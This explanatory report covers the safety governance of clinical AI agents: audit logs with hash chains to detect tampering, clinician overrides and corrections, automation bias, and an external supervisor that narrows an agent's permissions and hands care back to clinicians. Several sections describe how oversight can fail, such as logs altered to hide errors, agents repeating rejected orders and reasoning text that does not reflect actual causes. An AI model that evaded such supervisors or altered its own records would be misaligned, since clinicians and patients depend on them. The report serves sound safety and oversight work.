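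General software standards can fill part of this gap. OpenTelemetry, a widely used format for recording software activity, has conventions for model calls, agent steps and tool use, according to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). A hospital could keep the detailed record of each run in that format and the clinical events in FHIR, with the same run identifier in both. Without the shared identifier, an investigator would have to match thousands of records by time and patient.

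### Detecting later changes

Someone might alter a log to hide a mistake. In the potassium case, changing "06:00" to "12:00" in entry 1 would make the agent appear to have used a fresh result. Zheng and colleagues consider tampering with logs one of the simplest attacks on clinical agents.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. For each entry *eₜ*, software calculates

*hₜ* = SHA-256(*hₜ*₋₁ ‖ *eₜ*)

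SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit code, and ‖ joins the two items. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing the sample time in entry 1 changes *h*₁ and every hash after it. To check the log, software recalculates every hash and compares it with the stored one.

*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) tested tamper detection in software that connects medical device data to AI agents. When the researchers changed the first record in a four-record log, the software detected the change and refused to add more records. The mechanism worked on a small local file, but the test doesn't show that it would withstand a determined attack on a hospital.

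If someone deletes entry 4, the last in the chain, the first three entries still form a valid chain, and the physician's signature disappears without a trace. Someone who controls the whole log could also change entry 1 and recalculate every later hash. The hospital can prevent both kinds of concealment by regularly sending the latest hash to an independent party, such as an outside archive, because any later change to the entries covered by that hash will produce a different value. If the hospital sends a hash once an hour, up to an hour of recent entries remains unprotected.

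Even with a hash held outside, the chain can show only whether anyone has changed the covered entries, not whether they were true when the software wrote them. If the laboratory tool reports the wrong sample time, the chain preserves the wrong time. The chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never logged, because the omission leaves no break in it.

Comparing separate logs can expose some of these errors. HL7 expects each system involved in an event to create its own AuditEvent, and treats missing or conflicting records as possible signs of a problem. If the agent's log contains one potassium order and the order system's log contains two, the extra order could be a duplicate or could have come from someone else. This comparison works best when different people control the two logs.

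### Omissions and written reasoning

A log of actions does not show omissions, such as a repeat potassium test that the agent never booked. A separate ledger of unfinished duties can keep the test visible until it is done, but only if someone defined the duty beforehand.

The log should also include searches that returned nothing and lists of documents the agent could have opened. These records help investigators tell whether an error came from missing information or bad judgement. A log of final actions alone would not have shown the Charité researchers that agents had usually opened the misleading document.

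Investigators may also want the agent's reasoning. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* argues that investigators generally cannot reconstruct it faithfully from the software's saved state, so developers should record it during the run. The record preserves what the model wrote, but that text may not explain why the model acted as it did. In Omar and colleagues' test of altered guidelines, for example, an investigator could not have learned from the models' explanations for wrong choices how much the order of the excerpts mattered. Reasoning text can also influence graders, so the log should store it separately from the calls and results.

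A better way to test an explanation is to run the agent again with only one input changed. Investigators could give the potassium agent the noon value of 4.1 in place of 2.9 and see whether it still drafted an order. They would need to run the agent several times with each value because a model's output can vary. If the agent drafted an order in nine of ten runs with 2.9 and in none with 4.1, the old value would be a likely cause. If it drafted the order equally often with either value, replacing the copied data would not solve the problem. This test is possible only if the log contains the exact inputs and versions and the supplier still offers the old model.

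### Privacy and retention

The details that make a log useful also make it sensitive. The four potassium entries reveal a patient's kidney problem, treatment and test result, and how quickly a physician signed an order. HL7 warns that prompts may contain patient data and recommends tightly restricting access to AuditEvent records. A hospital that gives patients access to audit records should show them only events about their own care and may need to mask some content.

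Different readers need different views of the log. A pharmacist investigating the order needs the dose and laboratory values, while an engineer investigating slow software may need only times and error codes. The hospital should also record access to the log, since staff could otherwise use it to read about patients they are not treating. Passwords and access tokens should never enter the log. The software in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* removed a test credential before storing its record.

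Hospitals may need to delete old data, but removing an entry from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain. One solution is to store patient data separately and put only a hash of the data in the chained entry, so that the hospital can later delete the data and leave the chain intact. But a plain hash of a potassium value would offer little privacy. There are only 90 possible values from 1.0 to 9.9 in steps of 0.1, so anyone could calculate all the hashes and find the match. The software should combine each value with a long random number before hashing it, store that number with the patient data and delete both together.

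When setting a retention period, a hospital must balance privacy against the time problems take to appear. A wrong potassium dose may cause harm within hours, but a missed cancer follow-up may go unnoticed for years. The hospital could keep full prompts and results for a limited period, and a smaller record of actions, versions and decisions for longer. The smaller record would still show who signed an order, but investigators might be unable to rerun the case after the full data is deleted.

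### Who reads the log

Reading every entry would take too much time. On a ward with 40 runs a day and 27 tool calls per run, the average in PhysicianBench, the agent would make 1,080 calls a day. At ten seconds each, staff would need three hours a day to read them. If staff instead read two random runs a day and a fault affected one run in 200, they would read their first example after 100 days on average. By then, the fault would have affected about 20 runs.

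Software can search every run for known faults, such as an order based on a potassium result that was no longer the latest. Random samples help find faults that nobody has thought to search for. Staff should also read the full log after a harmful event or a near miss.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts reviewing logs after the agent acts, instead of approving actions beforehand, only if the actions are easy to reverse, there are too many to approve individually, and the hospital can reliably detect unusual ones before they cause harm. A draft appointment may meet those conditions, but a potassium dose does not, because it cannot easily be reversed once a nurse has given it.

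Investigations also depend on someone suspecting that the agent was involved. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, warn that staff may under-report events involving AI or attribute them to another cause. Patients may not know that a hospital used AI. Some health systems send every safety report that might involve a clinical AI tool to governance staff or an AI specialist. With access to the log, that reviewer could check whether an agent was involved even if the report did not mention one. Joyce and colleagues also call for hospitals to assign responsibility for reviewing monitoring results and safety events, because it is often unclear who is accountable for each tool.

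The case for agent logs rests mainly on how investigations work, not on measured benefits to patients. *TriAgent* (2026) describes an emergency decision-support system that records every module call, retrieved case and safety check. The system identified 85.0% of critical cases in a test on 1,000 past emergency visits with artificially incomplete descriptions, but this result concerns triage, and the paper states that any benefit to clinical safety still needs prospective study. The experiment with the medical device gateway tested whether software could detect an altered record. Neither result shows that agent logs shorten investigations or prevent harm. A direct test would give investigators the same known faults with either full logs or ordinary charts, then compare how quickly and how often they found the cause.

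### Legal duties in the United States and the EU

The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health information, already applies to most US hospitals. It requires them to have hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems containing or using this information (45 CFR 164.312(b)). They must also regularly review records of system activity, including audit logs (45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D)).

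Neither provision lists the fields that a log must contain. A log of which account opened which chart might satisfy the audit-control rule but would not reveal an outdated potassium value. The audit-control rule also sets no retention period. Under 45 CFR 164.316, hospitals must keep for six years the documentation that the Security Rule requires, but the text does not explicitly include every raw log entry.

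Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that systems the Act classes as high-risk can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. For a clinical agent, the provider would usually be the manufacturer and the deployer would be the hospital. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for certain biometric identification systems, so it does not specify whether a clinical agent must log the time of a blood sample.

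Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Deployers have the same duty under Article 26(6). Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. If the manufacturer stores the model's inputs and the hospital stores the orders, each must keep its own records. Their contract should therefore give investigators access to both and set the same retention period, because otherwise one set of records may be deleted before the other.

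These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The original Act set a date of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for these products and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The August 2028 date would probably apply to the potassium agent, because software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an outside assessment.

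## How clinicians reject or correct the agent

A clinician who notices an agent's error in time can keep it from reaching the patient, while an audit log helps investigators afterward. Clinicians override an agent when they decline or edit its proposal, correct it with a reason, or stop the run. A complete override changes the current action, the agent's later plan and the record.

### Four forms of override

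Suppose the potassium agent drafts an order for 20 mmol of potassium based on the 6 a.m. result of 2.9. The table shows what should happen after each form of override.

| Override | Current action | Later plan | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | The software discards the draft | The agent does not draft the same order again from the same result | The declined draft and who declined it |
| Edit | The software files the physician's version, such as 10 mmol | The agent plans from 10 mmol | Both versions |
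| Correct with a reason | The software discards or replaces the draft | The agent uses the noon result of 4.1 and reconsiders each step that relied on the 2.9 | The correction, its reason and its evidence |
| Stop | The software blocks further tool calls | A person takes over unfinished tasks | Completed, pending and cancelled steps |

An override that changes only the current action can lead to later errors. If the physician declines the order but the potassium value of 2.9 stays in the agent's stored summary, the agent may draft the order again that evening, and a night physician may sign it. If the physician halves the dose but the agent still assumes the patient received 20 mmol, it may interpret a small rise in potassium as treatment failure and propose more.

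Stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done. Any repeat tests it booked or duplicate orders it placed remain active.

Physicians can decline a draft with one click, but explaining what is wrong takes longer. If they are busy, they will want to know whether the explanation has any effect.

### Rejection compared with explanation

Chen and colleagues tested this on their ClinTraj cases. They took the first decision in each trajectory that an automated judge had flagged as unacceptable, potentially unsafe or based on unsupported facts. From that point, they ran the same system forward four times, with the same evidence and earlier decisions but different feedback:

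- no feedback
- a bare rejection that told the system to reconsider
- a structured correction, which gave the problem, the right action, the clinical reason, acceptable next steps and any false facts to retract
- the same correction in ordinary prose.

Annotators with clinical backgrounds then rated what the systems did at the next two checkpoints in 150 of these cases. The annotators did not know which feedback each system had received.

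| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next checkpoint | New potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

The prose version resolved 72.6% of errors, so the correction's effect depended on its content rather than its format. A bare rejection had almost no effect, since about as many errors disappeared without any feedback.

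Structured corrections still left many trajectories unsafe. Only 39.6% ended in what Chen and colleagues call safe recovery, meaning that the system resolved the error, made a defensible decision and introduced no new potentially unsafe problem within two checkpoints. In another 21.4%, the system fixed the error but introduced a new unsafe problem. In 12.6%, it fixed the error but its decision was still not defensible, and in 26.4% the error remained. After a bare rejection, at most 15.0% of cases can have ended in safe recovery, because only that share met the same criteria when judged at the next checkpoint alone.

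A language model wrote the corrections, and annotators rated only 72% of them clinically valid. Physicians might write better corrections because they know the patient, or worse ones because they are in a hurry. The clinicians also confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 cases. Among those 84, structured corrections resolved the error more often than bare rejections by 54 percentage points, compared with 49 overall, and the difference in new problems was about the same.

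### Why new problems follow a correction

Chen and colleagues suggest that systems keep following a correction after the evidence has changed. For example, a physician might tell the potassium agent at 1 p.m. to give no more potassium because the noon result was 4.1. If the patient then has severe diarrhoea and the 8 p.m. result is 3.0, an agent that still follows the instruction will leave the low potassium untreated.

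The data partly support this explanation. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a structured correction, compared with 13% after a bare rejection. If each affected case had one new problem, such claims occurred in about 6.3% of corrected cases and 2.6% of rejected ones. That 3.8-point difference is only about a third of the overall 10.5-point difference, so most of the increase probably has other causes.

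The timing offers little further support for the idea that corrections became outdated as results accumulated. In the Chinese hospital cases, as rated by the automated judge, new unsafe problems at the first checkpoint were 15.6 points more common after a correction than after a rejection. Over both checkpoints, the difference was 16.8 points. It should have grown more if corrections mostly became outdated in this way. However, new results also arrived before the first checkpoint, so some corrections may already have been out of date by then.

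Some of the corrections may also have been harmful, as annotators judged that 9% introduced a risk. Chen and colleagues consider this a small share, but it is close to the 10.5-point increase it might help explain. A system that accepts a correction may also change more of its plan, which creates more chances for error. The size of the increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 19.1 points. Chen and colleagues call for larger experiments that trace each unsafe element to its source.

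### What a correction should contain

A correction should give a reason, state when it expires and make the agent look at new results. In the potassium case, it could contain:

- **Instruction:** Give no potassium now.
- **Reason:** The noon result was 4.1, after a potassium drip.
- **Expiry:** The next potassium result or 8 p.m., whichever comes first.
- **Next step:** Retrieve the latest results and draft a new plan for a physician.

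The agent can use the clinician's reason for an instruction to decide which other steps to reconsider, and the night physician can use it to judge whether the instruction still applies. Software outside the model should track the condition under which the instruction expires, because the agent may otherwise keep following it too long.

Some corrections should not expire. If a physician tells the agent that a patient is allergic to penicillin, the allergy belongs in the patient's permanent record. With very short expiry times, physicians would also have to renew the same instruction repeatedly.

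The fresh review has to cover the whole plan. Chen and colleagues counted new problems only if they were unrelated to the original error, so an agent that rechecked only the corrected item could miss all of them. The hospital should therefore run its pre-action checks on every changed step. ClinTraj tested the content of corrections but not expiry conditions or fresh reviews, so the benefit of these two measures is unproven.

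### Whether clinicians notice errors

An override depends on a clinician noticing that something is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it, makes this less likely.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. Half received sound advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The group given flawed advice scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, and their top diagnosis was correct less often (76.1% against 90.5%). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model.

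The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below the baseline without AI. The review also reports that people rely more on advice that is hard to verify, and that explanations do not consistently help.

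Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with radiology residents, also found that more training was protective.

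Warnings about the model's reliability may help clinicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on assessments by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural errors that they would also make.

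These experiments used written cases or simulated advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in a trial with real patients. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by physicians who did not, so the trial found no sign that physicians were copying its assessments. But the notes would also have been similar if physicians had ignored the chatbot, so the finding does not show that they would catch its errors.

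### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Stronger evidence from practice comes from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians could press a button for advice from GPT-4o. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians adopted this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so at least some of it reached the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

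Clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, a lower rate than for the bad advice. At least part of this difference can be explained by how much the advice required them to change. A later check of the 37 most serious cases found that many were judgement calls, and that in most of these the model had endorsed or overlooked a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by changing nothing, while following beneficial advice usually meant revising the plan. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often the clinicians would have made the same mistakes without the tool.

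### Errors that clinicians and models share

When a clinician and a model make the same mistake, the clinician has no reason to object. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals measure how often this happens before adopting a model. Clinicians would first record their decisions without seeing the model's output. The hospital would then run the model on the same cases and count how often the clinician alone, the model alone or both were wrong.

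In their invented example, an audit of 1,000 cases finds that only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0% and both in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. The audit's 1.5% is 2.1 times that. The clinician is wrong in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong (1.5/7.5) and in 8.6% of the cases it gets right (8.0/92.5).

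Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than two models' errors differed from each other. This is a reason to have a physician, rather than a second model, check an agent's work. But a physician or a model can lose its independence after seeing the other's answer. In another study they cite, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. An agent's agreement with a physician's correction is therefore not an independent second opinion.

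Having clinicians decide first would preserve their independence but lose much of the time an agent saves by drafting orders. A hospital could reserve this for high-risk decisions. The audit also needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as independence predicts. With the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. At 40 runs a day, a ward would need 500 days to collect 20,000 cases.

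### Alert fatigue

Hospitals have long experience with clinicians who ignore computer warnings. Prescribing software warns about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions, but many warnings are irrelevant to the patient. Clinicians can see so many of these that they stop paying attention, which is called alert fatigue. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are justified. Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that clinicians in outpatient care overrode about 53% of drug alerts, and reviewers considered roughly half of the overrides they examined appropriate.

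Tired clinicians may override an agent's draft orders less often, because signing is often the quickest response. Fatigue has the opposite effect with drug alerts, where the quickest response is to dismiss the warning.

Newer warnings can have the same problem even when most are sound. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a later version of the Kenyan tool, which gave advice automatically as clinicians wrote their notes. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts, the most severe level, and rated 91.8% safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. The trial did not establish whether fatigue, distrust or something else was responsible.

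### Why the override rate misleads

Clinicians can override recommendations slightly more often than the agent is wrong and still miss most of its errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and clinicians override 60, only 20 of which were wrong. The override rate is 6% and the error rate is 5%, but 30 of the 50 errors (60%) got through, and clinicians rejected 40 sound recommendations. A manager therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether clinicians are checking carefully.

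The same override rate could hide very different results, as the table shows for three invented wards.

| Ward | Wrong recommendations overridden | Sound recommendations overridden | Override rate | Errors that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 6% | 0% |
| B | 20 | 40 | 6% | 60% |
| C | 0 | 60 | 6% | 100% |

A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. It may fall because the agent has improved or because clinicians have stopped reading.

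The rate also depends on what counts as an override. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians overrode 23.2% of the red-alert outputs if only ignored advice counts, and 80.5% if partly followed advice counts too. The panel rated all but 82 of the 1,000 outputs safe and appropriate, so at least 150 of the 232 that clinicians ignored had that rating.

A hospital therefore needs to estimate how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch and how many sound ones they reject. Independent reviewers could judge separate random samples of accepted and overridden recommendations, without knowing which had been accepted. Small samples give imprecise estimates. In the example, a sample of 100 of the 940 accepted recommendations would contain about three errors. The 95% confidence interval would be about 1% to 8.5%, so clinicians might have accepted anywhere from 10 to 80 wrong recommendations.

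### The argument over the clinician in the loop

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) argues that requiring clinicians to approve AI output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on this approval as a failsafe. The paper gives the example of a thyroid nodule that a clinician considers harmless but an AI tool flags as suspicious. Accepting the tool's output could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means more documentation, a conversation to reassure the patient and possible liability if the tool turns out to be right.

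Another approach is to keep the clinician's authority and support it better. *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of a group from industry, academia and clinical informatics. The group's safeguards include prioritising alerts, defining liability and preserving clinicians' power to override.

The Kenyan figures support both sides. Clinicians did not act on 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations, while software acting alone might have carried out all 115. But the other 67 reached the notes, so a hospital should not treat a signature as proof that an action is safe. Clinician review is worth keeping as one layer of protection, and its value depends on how much time and information the reviewer has.

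One option is to make review a separate task. In a version of AMIE designed for physician oversight, the system interviews the patient but gives no individual medical advice until a physician has reviewed its notes and proposed plan. Agweyu and colleagues report that, in a test with simulated patients, the system identified the most appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in most cases. The design gives the physician a clear point at which to edit or reject the plan. If each review took five minutes, a ward with 40 runs a day would spend more than three hours a day on reviews. The design would therefore suit a planned consultation better than an urgent potassium order.

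Another option is to reverse the roles, so that the clinician decides and the software looks for errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the Kenyan tool as a safety net of this kind. Clinicians keep some independence because they form a view before seeing the software's objection. However, they may not act on sound objections either, as the low uptake of red alerts in the later trial shows.

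### Human oversight in EU and US law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties, like the logging duties, would probably apply to the potassium agent from August 2028.

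The Act does not specify how an agent must respond to a clinician's objection, or what share of errors the overseer must catch. A manufacturer could provide buttons to decline and stop, but the agent might still repeat the error if the clinician only rejects its output, as systems usually did in ClinTraj.

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the software is not meant to be the main reason for a decision. The FDA explains these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. Under the revision, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that offers a single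 recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if it meets the other conditions.

A sound basis for reviewing the potassium order would include the sample time, the noon result and the protocol branch. But the exclusion covers software that supports a professional's decision, so it probably would not cover the agent's booking of blood tests without a signature. The condition also requires the software to let the physician review the basis for a recommendation, but does not require the physician to do so.

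## Withdrawing the agent's authority and handing over care

A hospital needs a rule for when an agent should lose its authority, because a clinician who can stop the agent at any time may still act too late to help the patient. For example, an agent may take a series of individually acceptable actions while the deadline for a blood test approaches, the last result goes out of date and the only reminder disappears. By the time someone objects, it may be impossible to arrange the test. The hospital needs this rule in addition to risk thresholds, which can send a doubtful run to a clinician, and corrections, which can fix one decision.

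*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, a conceptual paper by Jialin Liu and Siru Liu (November 2026), proposes that an agent should keep its authority over a patient's care only while people could still notice a problem, stop the agent, work out what has happened and move the patient to acceptable treatment.

### Recovery margin

Liu and Liu call the remaining opportunity for correction the recovery margin. It has at least three parts:

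- Biological reserve is whether the patient's condition still allows effective treatment.
- Operational reserve is whether staff can reach, test and treat the patient in time.
- Epistemic reserve is whether there is enough reliable information to recognise the problem and choose a response.

A hospital should track these reserves separately, because having more of one cannot make up for a dangerous shortage of another. A patient who feels well and lives beside the hospital still has little epistemic reserve if the last blood result is two months old. A missing result should count as uncertainty, not as a sign that the patient is well.

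Being able to undo an action is different from being able to redirect care. Staff cannot take back a tablet the patient has swallowed, but they can still redirect care if they are watching the patient and have a treatment ready. They can reopen a closed reminder with one click, but closing it can do lasting damage if nobody realises it needs reopening.

Liu and Liu consider the risk to depend on how long an agent runs, how many consequential actions it has taken since a clinician last reviewed the case, and how much those actions shape later decisions. For example, one inaccurate summary in the record can influence every clinician who reads it.

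### A postponed warfarin test

Their main example is a hypothetical patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much warfarin can cause bleeding and too little can allow a clot, so patients need regular blood tests. The result, called the INR, shows how slowly the blood clots. This patient's INR has been stable, but the next test falls due during a trip. Events then unfold as follows:

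1. Under a protocol that clinicians have approved, the agent postpones the test briefly and continues the usual dose.
2. It reports that the last INR was in the target range. This is true, but the INR may have changed since, for example because the patient started another medicine.
3. It has finished contacting the patient, so it closes that task. This removes the only reminder about the test.
4. The last result gets older, which reduces the epistemic reserve.
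5. Attempts to reach the patient fail, which reduces the operational reserve.
6. The deadline for the postponed test is now close, and nobody has confirmed an appointment. Software outside the agent detects this and narrows the agent's permissions.
7. The agent may still try to contact the patient, track the test and make recommendations. It may not postpone the test again or change the dose. The patient is not told to stop taking warfarin.
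8. The software sends the case to the clinic that manages the patient's warfarin. If nobody there accepts it in time, it goes to a backup service.
9. A clinician works out what has happened, accepts responsibility and arranges the test. The duty stays open until someone has reviewed the result and carried out or assigned any follow-up, or until a clinician cancels it with a recorded reason.

The sixth step has to come early enough for the remaining steps to work. A clinician might need 4 hours to accept the case, 1 hour to understand it, 24 hours to reach the patient, 24 hours to get a result and 3 hours to act on it. That makes 56 hours, or 72 with another 16 for delays, so if the deadline is 5 p.m. on Friday, the permissions should narrow at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. If nothing happened until Thursday evening, a clinician could still press the override button but would probably miss the deadline.

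These times are invented. Liu and Liu give no figures and say clinicians would have to set and validate the times for each kind of treatment.

### How the agent's permissions narrow

The trigger in the sixth step is a reauthorization boundary, a preset condition at which the agent's permissions narrow until a clinician renews them. With an alert alone, the agent could postpone the test again while it waited for someone to respond. The boundary marks when a clinician should decide whether the agent may continue, but it does not predict exactly when correction will become impossible.

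Liu and Liu propose four permission states. The table applies them to the warfarin patient.

| State | What the agent might be allowed to do |
|---|---|
| Delegated execution | Contact the patient and postpone a test within the protocol |
| Restricted execution | Contact the patient and track the test, but not postpone it |
| Recommendation only | Suggest a test date for a clinician to arrange |
| Human control | Take no part in decisions, though it may keep records if a clinician allows it |

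An agent does not have to pass through the states in order. If the patient reports heavy bleeding, for example, the software should suspend the agent's consequential actions and immediately start the hospital's usual emergency response.

The software that enforces these states must run outside the agent's planning loop, because an agent that has overlooked a test may also overlook its own mistake. This supervisor compares laboratory results, messages and health-record events with a list of unfinished duties. Fixed rules check for missed deadlines, duties without an owner and failed attempts at contact, and a clinician reviews anything ambiguous. A gate checks each consequential tool call against the agent's current permissions. The agent cannot change the supervisor's thresholds, its own permissions or the evidence needed to close a duty.

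A supervisor that runs as separate software can still fail at the same time as the agent. If both depend on one hospital network, an outage could stop the agent's reminders and the supervisor's alerts. Liu and Liu therefore call for regular signals that show the supervisor is running, and for backup routes that staff test by disabling the usual ones.

Before an agent regains its authority, a clinician must check that the conditions for delegation are met again, then explicitly renew that authority, stating what the agent may do and for how long. Improved numbers alone are not enough. If the warfarin patient finally answers the telephone, for example, the operational reserve has grown, but the test is still outstanding.

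### An owner for the repeat potassium test

The list of unfinished duties, which Liu and Liu call an obligation ledger, records what someone must do, by when and who is responsible. It would address the earlier case in which the agent booked a repeat potassium test for 8 p.m. and the result went to a doctor who had gone home. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Duty | Repeat the potassium test and act on the result |
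| Deadline | Review by 9 p.m. |
| Owner | Day physician, until the night physician accepts |
| Backup | Senior physician on call |
| Evidence needed to close | A result matched to this patient and this test, a documented review, and follow-up completed or assigned |

When the day physician prepares to leave at 7 p.m., the duty moves to the night physician only if the night physician accepts it. Otherwise, the day physician remains the owner and the supervisor contacts the backup. The agent's task may close once it has booked the test, but the duty stays open.

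Suppose the laboratory reports a potassium of 5.8 at 8:40 p.m. The entry stays open because nobody has acted on the result. If nobody has documented a review by 9 p.m., the supervisor contacts the senior physician. A value high enough to be an emergency should trigger an urgent call immediately.

The ledger must remain available when staff or software change. If the hospital replaced the agent at 7:30 p.m., the new agent would have no record of the test, but the ledger entry would still show who was responsible for it. Liu and Liu add a second list of the ways staff could detect or correct a problem, such as reminders, referrals and follow-up appointments. In the warfarin case, that list would show that closing the task had removed the last reminder.

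Naming an owner does not decide who is legally liable if the test goes wrong. It also works only if the owner has time to act. A hospital that assigned 60 duties to one night physician would have little protection, even if its ledger were complete.

### When a handover is complete

Liu and Liu consider a takeover complete only when the receiving clinician understands the relevant events and accepts responsibility for the open duties. Until then, the agent's permissions stay narrow and the previous owner remains responsible. Acknowledging an alert is not enough, because it shows only that someone opened it. A night physician treating another patient might tap "seen" and forget the message. If the software counted that as a takeover, it would stop contacting the backup, and nobody would be managing the patient's care.

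They base the handover's content on I-PASS, a structure clinicians use when passing patients to one another. The name stands for its five elements, shown here with details for the warfarin patient.

| I-PASS element | Example |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | No reported bleeding or new clot, but no current INR |
| Patient summary | Takes warfarin after a clot in a vein. Last INR 2.4, six weeks ago. Currently travelling |
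| Action list | Reach the patient, arrange a test by 5 p.m. on Friday and review the result |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | The agent postponed the test and closed its reminder. Two calls failed. Any bleeding needs urgent assessment |
| Synthesis by receiver | The clinician restates the plan and accepts the open duty |

The fourth row matters most when an agent is handing over care. The clinician taking over needs to know what the agent did, which safety measures its actions weakened and why it lost its authority. A summary that gave only the last INR and the dose would make the case look routine.

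Starmer and colleagues (2014), cited by Liu and Liu, found fewer medical errors after hospitals introduced a structured programme, built around I-PASS, for handovers between clinicians. The result may not carry over to agents, because a physician can answer a colleague's questions from memory of the patient, while an agent's answers may repeat an error in its own summary.

Weaver and DeLucia (2022) reviewed studies of how quickly and how well drivers take control when a car's automation reaches its limits. A fast response is weaker evidence of a good takeover in a hospital than in a car, because a driver can look at the road, while a clinician has to piece together days of care from records that the agent may have written or changed.

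### Interrupting the agent as a test

A hospital can test handovers by interrupting an agent partway through a simulated case and asking a clinician to take over. Some interruptions should be random, to show how well handovers work in general. Others should come when the recovery margin is low, because mistakes are likely to matter most then.

Liu and Liu suggest comparing clinicians who receive different information:

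- the health record alone
- the record and the agent's raw history
- the record and a structured handover
- the record and a structured handover, with added support for tracking the state of the patient's care.

The test should include some clinicians who have followed the case from time to time and others who are new to it. It should record how long each clinician takes to accept responsibility, which open duties they identify, how heavy they find the workload and how good their next decisions are. Researchers could also pause a simulation and ask participants what is happening, a method used in studies of pilots and other operators.

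Judging handover designs by speed alone could favour the wrong one. Suppose three duties are open. Clinicians given a short summary accept responsibility after 4 minutes but identify only one duty, while those given a structured handover take 9 minutes and identify all three. The extra 5 minutes are worthwhile for a warfarin test due in three days, but if the patient is bleeding, the clinician should start treatment first and learn about the other duties later.

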